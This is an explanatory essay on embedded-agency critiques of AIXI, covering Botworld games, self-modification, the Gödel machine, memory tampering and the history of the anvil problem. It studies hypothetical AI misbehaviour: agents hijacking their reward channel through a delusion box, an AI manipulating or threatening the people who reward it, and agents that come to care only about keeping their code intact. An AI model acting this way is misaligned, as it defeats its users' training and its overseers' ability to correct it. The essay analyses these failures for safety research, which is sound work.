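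Omega will drop its $100 on the third step if Rob has committed itself to dropping its $1 at the same time. Rob's computer is far too big for Omega to simulate, so Omega reads only the first eight registers and checks that they have a fixed form. This test may reject some honest robots, but Omega only cares about not being cheated.

| Register | Required contents |
|---|---|
| R0, R1, R2 | The usual places for the running program, its input and its output |
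| R3 | Nothing |
| R4 | The command to drop the cargo |
| R5 | A loop that waits for the next step of the game and then runs R6 |
| R6 | Instructions to copy R4 into the output and then run R7 |
| R7 | A loop that waits for the next step and then runs anything Rob likes |

A robot with these registers is certain to drop its cargo on its next turn. It can get its old program back afterward, because R7 can finish by loading that program from a later register.

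To win, Rob has to do one thing on each step:

1. Move right, into Omega's cell.
2. Rewrite the eight registers so that Omega finds the commitment.
3. Drop the $1 cargo while Omega drops the $100.
4. Pick up the $100.
5. Move left, back home.

Soares wrote a small program that does this. He then considered what would happen if Rob ran AIXItl. AIXItl receives its percepts from Rob's input register, and whatever it writes in the output register becomes Rob's action. The reward is the value of the cargo in the left cell if Rob is home at the end, and zero otherwise. The game repeats indefinitely, and Rob's computer keeps its contents between rounds.

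AIXItl can never get the $100, even by accident, because it controls only the output register, and no command it can write there changes the other registers. When Omega inspects Rob, it finds AIXItl's program and keeps its own cargo. More training doesn't help. Rob can read Omega's code, and after enough rounds AIXItl might predict Omega perfectly, including how it would treat a robot with the right registers. But AIXItl would still have no action that turns Rob into such a robot, so the best it can do is keep its $1. Soares adds that the full AIXI would fail the same way in an imaginary Botworld that could run it.

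### The HeatingUp game

Soares admitted that an opponent who demands a particular arrangement of registers is unrealistic. In his HeatingUp game, Omega needs only a thermometer. Rob chooses to cooperate with Omega or exploit it, and Omega chooses to cooperate or defect.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | 1 each |

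Rob must do a long calculation before it can exploit Omega. The calculation warms Rob's hardware, and Omega can measure the change. A suspicious Omega may defect whenever Rob heats up and cooperate whenever Rob stays cool. Rob should then cooperate without thinking hard, which earns 2 every time.

AIXItl must run its full set of programs in every cycle, however easy the choice is, so Rob heats up, Omega defects and each gets 1. Over 100 rounds, AIXItl earns 100, while a program that always cooperates without any calculation earns 200.

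AIXItl would also have trouble finding out what was wrong, because Omega defects in every round, whichever action AIXItl picks. The simple hypothesis that Omega always defects fits this history perfectly, and a hypothesis that mentions heat would probably need extra bits.

A reader suggested that Rob could run hot on purpose in every round and still cooperate most of the time, so that Omega would learn nothing from its temperature. If Rob cooperates with probability *p*, Omega gets 2*p* on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Omega does better by cooperating when *p* is above one half. Rob's strategy is good against an opponent who adjusts to Rob's behaviour, but it fails against the Omega that Soares described, which openly defects against any hot opponent.

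Another objection was that people would lose these games too. Nobody can will their brain to stop giving off heat, or reprogram it into a fixed list of commands. Soares replied that human limits are no reason to lower the standard for an ideal agent. Someone else pointed out that people can work around these limits by physical means, such as sitting in an ice bath or taking a drug that makes them think less.

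AIXItl could perhaps learn to use the ice if it had a robot body, because packing the machine in ice is an ordinary action and Omega's change of behaviour would show up in its percepts. The drug is harder because, although AIXItl might learn that rewards rise after something slows its processor, it would still plan each later step as if its full search would choose the action.

### Could AIXItl rewrite itself and then recover?

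An obvious fix for the Precommitment game is to connect AIXItl's output to Rob's program registers. One reader argued that this would only change the robot's wiring. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs some part that turns its output into movement, and if that part has no command for "move right", even the cleverest program will do badly. On this view, Soares blamed AIXItl for a failure caused by the poor set of actions he had given it.

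Soares answered that an agent connected to its own program would no longer be AIXItl. The theorems about AIXItl assume that the same program runs in every cycle. If the first action can install any program, the program that runs in the second cycle may not even have a model of its environment. A reader who agreed with him on this point thought the agent would almost certainly break itself, because it would start rewriting its program before it knew what the changes did.

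A more careful proposal was to put AIXItl inside a wrapper, a surrounding program that lets it rewrite the machine and then brings it back. The wrapper repeats four steps:

1. It gives AIXItl the current contents of the machine as a percept.
2. It reads AIXItl's action, which is a complete new program for the machine.
3. It saves a copy of the machine, including AIXItl, in a register that isn't running.
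4. It runs the new program, which always ends by restoring the copy.

The new program has no direct access to the copy, and the wrapper accepts only programs that are certain to finish. AIXItl is then like a programmer who receives reports about a distant robot and sends back instructions, but it doesn't represent the fact that it is running on that robot.

This looks like a good answer to the Precommitment game as Soares set it up. Omega lets R7 load anything, so R7 can restore AIXItl from a later register. The rule that every program must finish would need a minor exception for the waiting loops, which end only when Botworld begins a new step. The wrapper might even help in the HeatingUp game. AIXItl could write a short program that cooperates for the next hundred rounds, and its computation-heavy search would not run again until they were over.

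The wrapper works because it always restores AIXItl to make the next choice, as AIXItl assumes will happen. But there is still a boundary between agent and world, which now separates AIXItl and its backup from everything AIXItl is allowed to change. The reader who proposed the scheme acknowledged that AIXItl would still not understand that it might die, and that something in the environment could damage the backup. An Omega that required an empty backup register would defeat the scheme, unless the designer had let AIXItl choose where to keep the backup.

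Soares accepted that a useful variant of AIXItl could probably be given access to its own program, but he thought this was a backwards way to study self-modification when researchers already had models designed for that purpose. This criticism is weaker than his original claim that AIXItl cannot change its program at all, but the wrapper does less to refute it.

### Does the winning program prove anything?

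Soares's program wins because he knew the rules when he wrote it. Readers objected that its advantage over AIXItl therefore has nothing to do with dualism. Soares agreed that a fixed list of moves is hardly a rational agent. He wanted a general program that could learn the game and then win it, but he did not have one. He argued only that such a program ought to be possible, since Rob can read Omega's code and repeat the game for as long as it needs.

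Soares was attacking the claim that AIXItl is superior to every other program with the same limits on length and computing time. For this purpose, the designer's knowledge doesn't matter, because one better program refutes the claim, whoever wrote it. But Hutter's theorem is narrower than this claim. It compares AIXItl only with programs that have a proof of how well they will do, as one reader pointed out, and it concerns agents that stand outside their environment. The games show that the theorem does not carry over to a machine whose registers or heat affect the outcome, but they don't contradict it.

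It is less clear that a learner without the dualist assumption would win. An agent that can rewrite its own registers can also destroy itself with one bad rewrite, and it has to learn which rewrites are bad. The reader who had predicted that a self-rewriting AIXItl would break itself thought the same of any agent without detailed knowledge of its world. Such an agent could survive long enough to learn only if it was hard for it to rewrite itself by accident. This is the problem of traps again, and Soares's games don't show how any agent would solve it.

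### Can AIXI learn which machine it runs on?

Several readers thought that AIXI could discover the connection between itself and its hardware from evidence. One reader imagined a program that simulates the whole room around AIXI, down to the voltages on its wires, with a computable approximation in place of AIXI's processor. As evidence came in, AIXI would favour such programs and learn that the room contains a robot that behaves very much as it does.

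Soares agreed that AIXI could reason about changes to such a robot, but denied that it would identify itself with the robot. AIXI would expect to go on choosing actions independently of the robot, whatever happened to it.

A hypothesis that simulates the robot must still take an action from AIXI as input at every step. The robot's simulated circuits may calculate what to do next, but the result has no effect because AIXI's planning formula determines how the robot's arm moves. If a laser cuts the simulated processor in half, the hypothesis can represent the damage in full detail, but the formula will still supply an action for the next step.

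But a hypothesis can also ignore the actions it receives. Another reader described programs in which AIXI's output works normally until a rewrite and has no effect afterwards. Some other part of the simulated world, which he called the successor, then controls the robot. These programs are certainly in AIXI's hypothesis class. Under such a hypothesis, AIXI can influence later rewards only by choosing a good successor before it loses control, which is how a sensible self-modifying agent should think.

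Suppose AIXI would earn a total reward of 5 over the rest of its life if it left its program alone, and that it can install a successor that would earn 8. If it gives probability *s* to the successor hypothesis, and otherwise expects to go on earning 5 by its own choices, installation is worth 8*s* + 5(1 − *s*), which is more than 5 if *s* is above zero. If the successor would earn only 2, installation is worth 2*s* + 5(1 − *s*), which is less than 5 for any such *s*. So even a small *s* would be enough to make AIXI choose good rewrites and avoid bad ones when nothing else is at stake.

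Critics objected that the successor must be computable, so AIXI cannot represent a rewrite that turns it into a slightly different AIXI. They also objected that AIXI must predict which successors are good before its first drastic rewrite, when it has never seen what follows one. The reader who proposed the idea thought that built-in caution or a human guardian could keep the agent safe until it had learned enough. This resembles teaching a robot about anvils through small injuries and is about as plausible. An agent could begin with rewrites that are easy to undo.

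### Agents whose code is part of the world

Three years before Soares's games, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) treated the agent's program as something the environment can read and overwrite. Its companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, also dealt with agents that change their own code, and the two together won a prize named after Solomonoff.

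Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent that closely resemble AIXI but can also alter their own inputs, using an imaginary device called a delusion box. The agent can program the box to replace what the world sends it with any input it chooses.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Gives itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Shows itself those observations |
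| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Makes its inputs easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about the environment | Avoids relying on it, since false inputs teach it nothing about the world |

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would want. The agents become mortal when the environment can also overwrite the programs that make their choices. Ring and Orseau conclude that, under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Its box already gives it the highest possible reward, so it can gain nothing more from the world, but a change to its program could stop it from using the box.

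This is almost the reverse of what Soares expected from AIXI, which sees no need to protect its program. Ring and Orseau's agent, unlike AIXI, takes into account that its program can change, but this would not make it good at the Precommitment game. Once it had a delusion box, it would have no reason to seek Omega's $100. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) later let the environment compute the agent as well as modify it.

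### When is the power to self-modify harmless?

An agent that understands self-modification might still use it badly. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt et al. (2016) conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what a change to itself will do and judges the results by its current utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes.

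An example shows why both conditions matter. A robot values stamps at 1 point each and can collect five in the ten steps it has left. It can also press a button that immediately gives it one stamp and replaces its utility function with one that awards a point for every step, whatever happens. After that, it would have no reason to collect more stamps.

| How the robot judges the button | Value of pressing it | Value of leaving it alone | Choice |
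|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change to itself | 1 + 5 = 6 | 5 | Presses it by mistake |
| Anticipates the change but uses the new utility function | 10 | 5 | Presses it on purpose |
| Anticipates the change and uses the current utility function | 1 | 5 | Leaves it alone |

AIXI makes the mistake in the first row because it assumes the same rule will keep choosing its actions after the button is pressed. A robot that reasons as in the last row would still accept useful changes. In the Precommitment game, it would rewrite its registers because its present utility function ranks $100 above $1.

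### The Gödel machine

In 2003, long before Botworld, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design for an agent that rewrites itself, which he called the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a search for mathematical proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code and goal, and what is known about its environment. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite is worth more than keeping the present program and continuing to search, the machine carries out the rewrite. It can replace any part of itself, including the proof search.

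AIXItl searches for proofs only to determine which candidate programs to consult. The part that searches and chooses never changes. A Gödel machine can evaluate whether to replace its entire program with another.

In principle, this is what the Precommitment game requires. If the axioms described Omega's code and how Botworld's registers work, the machine could prove that the required rewrite leads to the $100, though it would have to find the proof in time. R7 could contain fixed instructions to pick up the cargo and go home, so the machine would not have to predict what a complicated agent would do on the last two steps.

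The Gödel machine thus avoids AIXI's mistake by starting with knowledge that AIXI has to learn. Its axioms must describe the machine and its world correctly, much as Soares's hand-written program relies on the rules of the game. It also rejects any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, however good the change is. In an unfamiliar world, where evidence is never conclusive, useful proofs about a rewrite may be hard to find unless the axioms include suitable probabilities.

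Another difficulty arises when the new program will itself rely on proofs. Ideally, the old program could verify that whatever its successor proves is true. But a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that all its own theorems are true, so a machine that requires this guarantee may be unable to approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. MIRI lists the difficulty of being confident about one's own future actions among the problems that Botworld was meant to make concrete.

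The question mattered to Soares because an agent that went through an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of self-improvement, would have to redesign itself many times without losing its goals. AIXI's definition assumes that its future versions will behave well. Fallenstein and Soares explain that an agent that sees its future versions as part of the environment has to establish this for itself.

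## What does AIXI leave out about the hardware an agent runs on?

AIXI's formula turns a history into an action. A machine that followed the formula would need a memory for the history, a processor for the calculation and a device that delivers its rewards, all physical objects that other objects can change. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), the AI researcher Daniel Dewey distinguishes an abstract agent, which is a mathematical function from histories to actions, from an agent implementation, which is a physical structure that computes such a function as long as nothing around it interferes.

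The theorems about AIXI concern the abstract agent, so they apply to an implementation only while its hardware works as intended. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) adds that a program's performance always depends on the hardware that interprets it, so any claim about the program alone is subjective. It compares the idea of a software mind in a hardware body to Descartes' theory that mind and body interact through the pineal gland.

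### Heat in the memory

In Soares's HeatingUp game, a warm processor revealed information to an opponent. Heat can also damage the processor, and a cosmic ray (a fast particle from space) can flip a bit in memory. Either could change a stored probability or a program instruction. The machine might keep producing actions, but they would no longer be the ones the formula selects.

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and a choice of two jobs. Working beside a furnace earns a reward of 1 per step, and working in the yard earns 0.7. After each step beside the furnace, there is a 10% chance that the heat scrambles the robot's program, and from then on it earns nothing.

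| Job | Value if the planner takes its own reasoning for granted | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Furnace | 10 | 6.5 |
| Yard | 7 | 7 |

A planner that always assumes its reasoning is reliable chooses the furnace, even though the yard is better. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take large risks if it does not recognise that something could alter its memory or computing device.

AIXI's hypothesis class includes programs in which heat changes the effect of an action. If overheating has sometimes swapped left and right, AIXI can treat this as a fact about its arm and select left to move the arm right. This works if the fault is in the arm's wiring, but not if the heat has scrambled the program that chooses actions, because no intact planner then remains to make the correction. AIXI's formula assumes that the planner stays intact.

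In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau distinguishes damage to an agent's body from damage to its brain. Even a dualist agent can predict that an anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs, because they are part of its environment. He considers the usual framework quite safe as long as the brain never breaks or ages and is immune to drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic waves. Otherwise, the agent may not compute the way it assumes it will. Orseau expects this to matter more for machines than for people, because source code is easier to tamper with than a brain.

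### A sensor pointed at its own circuits

In the full version of *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia suggests attaching a scanner that sweeps over AIXItl's transistors and reports what it finds through the agent's percepts. The agent could then learn how its computations correlate with the state of its circuits, and Xia thinks this solves the problem.

Bensinger accepts that the agent would learn the correlation. Suppose a transistor switches on whenever the camera sees a red light. AIXI would soon predict the scanner's reports about that transistor, perhaps including what the scanner would report after somebody melted it. But such a report is just another percept, so AIXI can predict it correctly and still plan as if melting the transistor would leave its own reasoning about red lights unharmed.

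Hutter expects AIXI to form a model of its hardware even without a scanner, by watching its own movements through a camera. In Wyeth's summary of Hutter's view, the model may leave out the part that produces and stores the actions, which is the part the furnace would damage.

A statistician commenting on *The Problem with AIXI* objected that a hypothesis with the right physics will correctly predict what reaches the input registers after somebody melts a transistor. He also expected such hypotheses to be shorter than dualist ones. Another reader replied that every useful hypothesis has to single out the agent's hardware anyway, to match AIXI's own percepts and actions.

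Bensinger replied that AIXI can consider every way the world might be, but not every way AIXI might be located in that world. This doesn't fully answer the statistician, since correct predictions are enough for good choices, whatever AIXI believes about itself. But the correct predictions come from programs that ignore AIXI's actions once the circuit has melted, like the successor programs in the debate about self-modification. As in the anvil problem, it is unsettled whether AIXI would give these programs enough weight.

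AIXI might also learn the connection by experiment. One commenter imagined that it notices a large computer whose outputs always match its own, makes a trivial change to the computer, and finds that its actions briefly stop having their usual effect. It then has a reason to be careful, because without the computer it could no longer influence its rewards. Bensinger called this a reasonable scenario but thought AIXI would still see the computer as a tool, and people take more risks with a useful toy than with their own brains. Treating the computer as an irreplaceable tool might be enough to keep the robot away from the furnace, but it helps less against a kind of damage AIXI has never observed, because AIXI can't reason from what happened to other minds like its own.

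### When the world rewrites the past

AIXI keeps a perfect record of its actions and percepts, which the environment cannot alter. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed this protection but left the agent's program untouched. In its model, the environment supplies the agent's entire memory at every step. The environment may just add the latest action and observation to the old record, but it can also cut, alter or invent the record.

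The agent can detect some forgeries by comparing each recorded action with the one it would have chosen, as in Wyeth's proposal for an AIXI that avoids anvils.

But an environment can pass this test and still deceive the agent. For example, it could let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five from the record and change the last remaining observation. The agent did choose every action in the shortened record, so it finds nothing wrong. If the environment keeps doing this, the agent will remember only about 500 of its first 1,000 steps.

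A reliable clock would expose this trick because the record would be too short. To avoid this, the environment has to fill the gap with invented steps, which requires predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that this is possible for some agents. In certain environments, a reinforcement learning agent eventually stops exploring, and its behaviour becomes simple enough for a computer to predict. The same can happen to an agent that seeks correct predictions. Either agent could repeatedly receive false memories without noticing.

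An agent that seeks knowledge is harder to deceive because no environment can consistently predict its next experiment. Orseau and Ring think that an environment could forge the agent's memory only a finite number of times without detection. They argue for this but don't prove it, and they admit that their argument doesn't rule out forgeries that systematically transform the old record. Encryption isn't a general solution either, because in many environments the agent can't write to its own memory.

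Orseau and Ring prove that tampering with an agent's memory can make a fixed rule do worse than tossing a coin. Their proof uses a game with two buttons. After every step without a reward, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same short record. From the third step on, the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses a different button from the one it pressed on the second step. An agent with a fixed rule always sees the same record, so it always presses the same button and never gets a reward. An agent that tosses a coin gets the reward about half the time. AIXI follows a fixed rule, which is enough for the best possible result when its memory is secure, but in this game it would get nothing.

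An agent that knows about tampering can't take its past for granted, and doesn't even know how many steps it has lived through. To work out how it reached its present memory, it would have to simulate its own choices from every earlier memory it might have had, and each of those choices raises the same question. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over all the actions the agent could have taken. They give a memory $m$ the probability

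$$P(m) = \sum_{q} w_q \sum_{t} \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\, f_q(m,t)$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, and $f_q(m,t)$ is the share of all action sequences of length $t$ after which $q$ would leave the agent with memory $m$. The factor $\gamma_t$ gives less weight to later steps, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of these factors.

Suppose the agent finds a memory of twenty ones. One possible environment writes a one at every step, so it produces this memory after twenty steps whatever the agent does, and $f$ is 1. Another copies the agent's actions into its memory. Only one of the 2^20 possible binary action sequences would produce twenty ones, so $f$ is about one in a million. If both environments have similar prior weights, the agent should conclude that the ones came from the world and not from its own choices. Orseau and Ring concede that there may be no perfect way to assign these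 probabilities.

### The delusion box

AIXI can represent interference with its reward device without knowing about its own circuits. A program in its hypothesis class can model the wire that carries the reward, the button at the other end and a robot arm that can reach both. Hutter thought AIXI would probably resist such interference. But according to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

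Ring and Orseau formalize this possibility with their delusion box. In each cycle the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a small program, which the box runs on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At the start, the box passes observations on unchanged.

A reinforcement learning agent would set the box to report the maximum reward of 1, but it may not be sure that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to this, and let *r* be the average reward it would earn without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), since the agent cannot earn more than 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

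$$p > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If it would otherwise earn 0.5 per step, this happens once *p* is above 2/3.

The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for each step of delay. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly and three to fake the evidence, it will use the box when *p* is above 2^(−7), or 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent may need a thousand wrong predictions to identify the rules of its particular world, but perhaps only ten to become fairly sure that the world contains some kind of delusion box. It then programs the box to send it a predictable sequence and never learns the rest of the world's rules.

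The knowledge-seeking agent might use the box occasionally, but constant use would block the information it needs to learn which of the many worlds with a box it lives in. Orseau told MIRI that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked, because the agent already knows anything it would put into its own inputs. This early version could also mistake noise for information and stare forever at a television tuned to no channel. Orseau said in the interview that he, Tor Lattimore and Hutter were finishing a paper on a new version without this defect.

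Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive other information, because the box only has to change the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they blind themselves to the world.

This failure comes from the agent's aim, not from dualism. The reinforcement learning agent is right that the box will give it more reward, and an agent that understood its own hardware perfectly would make the same choice if it had the same aim. One response, proposed by Bill Hibbard, is to change the aim so that the agent calculates the value of an outcome from its model of the environment instead of from its raw inputs. False inputs would then be useless to it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but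 points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, since it might shoot itself after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

The agents face a greater risk when the environment can rewrite their programs. Ring and Orseau find that the reinforcement learning agent then cares only about keeping its code intact, but they show this only for a special case. In that case, the agent knows the rules of its environment from the start, and the environment can replace it only with a "simpleton" that always acts in the same way and sets the box to report a reward of 0. They expect learning agents to behave similarly in more realistic conditions, but they do not prove this.

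They are less definite about the other agents. A goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent has to watch for danger to survive, but watching an unpredictable world leads it to make wrong predictions. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more cautious but keeps exploring, because it learns nothing from survival alone.

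### Moving the agent into the world in stages

In all these models, a machine outside the world still runs the agent's program. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which Orseau and Ring presented at a conference in Oxford in 2012, removes that machine too. It does so by combining two older ideas and then moving the agent into its environment.

Shane Legg had turned AIXI into a measure of intelligence that scores any agent by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest score, but a real machine built to its definition would calculate forever and never act. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, from 1995, starts with a particular computer and considers only programs that can run on it. Each program gets a fixed time per step, such as 0.01 seconds, and the computer performs a default action if the program hasn't finished. The best program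 is the one with the highest average utility under these limits.

Orseau and Ring combine the two measures and let the program rewrite itself, so at each step it outputs both an action and the program for the next step. They then hand control to the environment in two further stages.

| Agent | What determines its next program | What runs the program |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Nothing, since the program never changes | An unlimited machine outside the world |
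| Self-modifying bounded agent | The agent | A limited machine outside the world |
| Space-embedded agent | The environment, after the agent proposes a program | An unlimited machine outside the world |
| Space-time-embedded agent | The environment | The environment |

A space-embedded agent can predict that engineers will update its code or that an accident will damage it. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot make such predictions even in principle. But once the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learning agent can do as well as every other in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

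At the last stage, the agent is a pattern of bits in the world, and the laws of that world carry out its computations. The designers no longer need to set a time limit because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. They do need to limit the length of the initial program, since otherwise the best one might be infinitely long. With a limit of $l$ bits, the definition is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\,:\,\ell(\pi_1)\,\le\, l} V(\pi_1)$$

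$$V(\pi_1 \dots \pi_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1 \dots \pi_{t-1}) \times \big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_1 \dots \pi_t) + V(\pi_1 \dots \pi_t)\big]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the program the designers install, and $\pi_t$ is the contents of the agent's part of the world at step $t$. The designers' model of the world, $\rho$, gives the probability of each possible next state. Their utility function $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much step $t$ counts. The second line averages over everything that could happen to the program, and the first picks the program with the highest average.

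AIXI's formula has a "max" for every future cycle, but this definition has only one, at the start. After that, the environment determines what the program does and what it becomes, including whether it overheats. If the furnace robot's designers ignore discounting and have an accurate model of the heat, they will value a program that goes to the furnace at about 6.5 and one that goes to the yard at 7, so they will install the yard program.

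### What "best" then means

The best program is the one the designers should install, given their utility function, their model of the world and the limit on length. It does not have to contain the utility function or reason about it. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under simple rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells with a pattern inside it called its heart, and the utility is 1 at every step while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter the square and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. It might need sophisticated ways to detect and avoid gliders, but the definition does not require any particular method.

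Orseau and Ring say that only the process that sets the agent's initial program, such as its programmers, makes a genuine choice. The programmers are part of the world, so even their choice follows from the world's initial conditions. After the first step, it may also become unclear which cells of the grid still count as the agent and which are its surroundings. The utility function can then depend on the whole grid.

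This approach avoids making an agent predict its own predictions, because the definition compares the results of all the programs, and the winning program reasons about itself only as much as is useful. But an actual program that rewrites itself may still have to decide whether to trust its successor. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announces Fallenstein and Soares's work on self-reference, calls the embedded model a better fit for the real world. It also reports that, in one model based on formal logic, naive approaches can lead to incorrect reasoning that lets an agent put off an important task forever.

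Wyeth and Hutter grant that the space-time-embedded model seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Orseau had already answered a similar complaint when he spoke to MIRI in 2013. He agreed that the framework can describe even a stone, which ignores its inputs and always gives the same output. But he thought such generality was necessary because an AI that copies itself across many computers and robots is hard to identify as a single thing. He blamed the difficulty of using the framework on the real world.

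This defends the model's accuracy well, but it doesn't make the model more useful to a designer. AIXI's formula at least describes a method of predicting with short programs and planning ahead. With the space-time definition, the designer's only instruction is to install whatever program would turn out best, and finding that program requires a good model of the universe. Orseau and Ring admit that they greatly lack insight into this. They do mention one relevant fact, that our universe allows intelligent patterns to last for a long time, partly because those patterns have skulls.

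## Who had seen these problems by mid-2014, and how clearly?

The earliest known argument that AIXI's design stops it from solving certain problems dates from 2003, and the first formal model of an agent that is fully part of its world dates from 2012. By the time *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, critics had publicly described AIXI's trouble with its own destruction, program and hardware. But much of this criticism appeared on a mailing list, in blog comments and in footnotes, where someone who mainly read academic journals could easily miss it.

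These writings also differ in how much they establish. Some are passing mentions of a problem or questions about it. Others are detailed arguments, with a concrete case or a chain of reasoning that a reader can check. A few contain formal models that define the agent and its world precisely enough to prove theorems about them.

### Hutter's caveats

Hutter noticed some of these problems himself between introducing AIXI in 2000 and publishing his book about it in 2005. His remarks on robots with worn parts and flat batteries come from a technical report he dated 17 January 2003. The report became a chapter in a 2007 book on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any kind of problem.

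Hutter presented these breakdowns as a difficulty of learning from scratch, and did not trace them to his formula's assumption that the agent will always make the next choice. He also considered that a clever agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, but he called this a problem that any successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI.

One LessWrong user later recalled raising the argument about reward hacking with Hutter in 2002 and getting no reply. Another said that Hutter discussed the subject at the 2010 AGI conference and claimed he could prove that AIXI would leave its reward channel alone in some cases, but not in all. In February 2012, Hutter still listed the effect of mortality on decisions among the philosophical questions his theory raised.

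### A challenge on the AGI mailing list

In 2003 Yudkowsky was arguing on the AGI mailing list with Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente. Goertzel expected to learn how to give an AI good values by raising a young one and seeing what happened. Yudkowsky thought that a wrong theory might appear to work until the AI became too powerful to correct. He wanted to test Goertzel's intuitions on AIXI because its definition is complete, so nobody can answer an objection by promising to add a feature later.

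Yudkowsky claimed that people can easily solve some physically possible problems that AIXI cannot solve even in principle. Goertzel replied that he didn't see this and didn't believe it. Legg, who later wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, guessed that Yudkowsky would ask the machine to judge mathematical statements like Gödel's sentence, which is true but unprovable within its own system. Yudkowsky said he had something quite different in mind and would expect AIXItl to do far better than people at Legg's test. He wanted a fair challenge that resembled real situations and measured success only by reward.

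Later readers summarised his challenge as a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But two identical machines in identical situations will make the same move, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each, and a player who knew this would cooperate. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its opponent's move comes from the same calculation as its own, so it might defect.

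This objection is strongest when the game is played only once. If the game repeats, a very short program can describe an opponent that always copies the agent's move. AIXI could learn this rule and cooperate, though without an explanation of why it holds.

The exchange contains a worked argument, but Yudkowsky kept part of the reasoning to himself. He said AIXI failed because it couldn't handle "Golden correlations", a term he had explained to only two other people, and he referred to a large body of unpublished theory. He also admitted that he had not thought very hard about AIXI. Goertzel said he hadn't either and had no time to do so that week.

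The list's archive was public, but it is hard to tell whether Hutter saw Yudkowsky's challenge. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a page on his website that collects comments from the list, does not include it. Several of the comments there concern how much computation AIXI needs, and one contributor praises the work but calls some of its unstated assumptions "subtly misleading".

The argument also remained hard to find. Around 2011 a LessWrong reader asked where Yudkowsky had published the detailed critique of AIXI he had planned. Another reader pointed to the messages from 2003. The first reader concluded that Yudkowsky had never posted the critique on LessWrong, and thought that AIXI's flaws might be obvious to most regulars but that somebody should still write them down. One reader in the discussion objected that in the original argument Yudkowsky had judged minds by a few hand-picked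 games, when a designer could invent other games to make any feature of a decision rule look bad. Someone else replied that the prisoner's dilemma was not an odd choice, because it is the standard example of a cooperation problem.

### Where the anvil came from

The earliest traceable use of the anvil image is in a comment by Yudkowsky. According to Fox's *Anvil Problem*, he posted it on 15 March 2008 under a post called *Qualitatively Confused*. The post first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky contributed to before LessWrong existed, and later moved to LessWrong with its comments.

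Yudkowsky was answering someone who had written that AIXItl would give us a working AI if we had enough computing time. He said this was a common claim but a false one. He predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would each eventually drop an anvil on themselves "just to see what happens", because neither could conceive of an outside event changing its own computations. He added that AIXI could not understand the concept of drugs, let alone suicide.

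Hutter had also made an analogy to drugs, but his was about interference with the reward channel, which AIXI can represent, while Yudkowsky's was about a change to the process that chooses actions.

The comment gives a reason for its prediction but no derivation, so it is closer to a passing remark than a worked argument. It also mentions two other problems. Anyone with enough computing power to run AIXItl could build other programs of similar size, and AIXItl could not model some of the things in such a world. AIXItl also contains a theorem prover that checks its candidate programs, which Yudkowsky called a magical part. Years later, a commenter who knew the mathematics wrote that he had never seen anyone argue the anvil problem very rigorously. He accepted that AIXI might fail to learn to protect itself, but pointed out that this does not prove AIXI will destroy itself.

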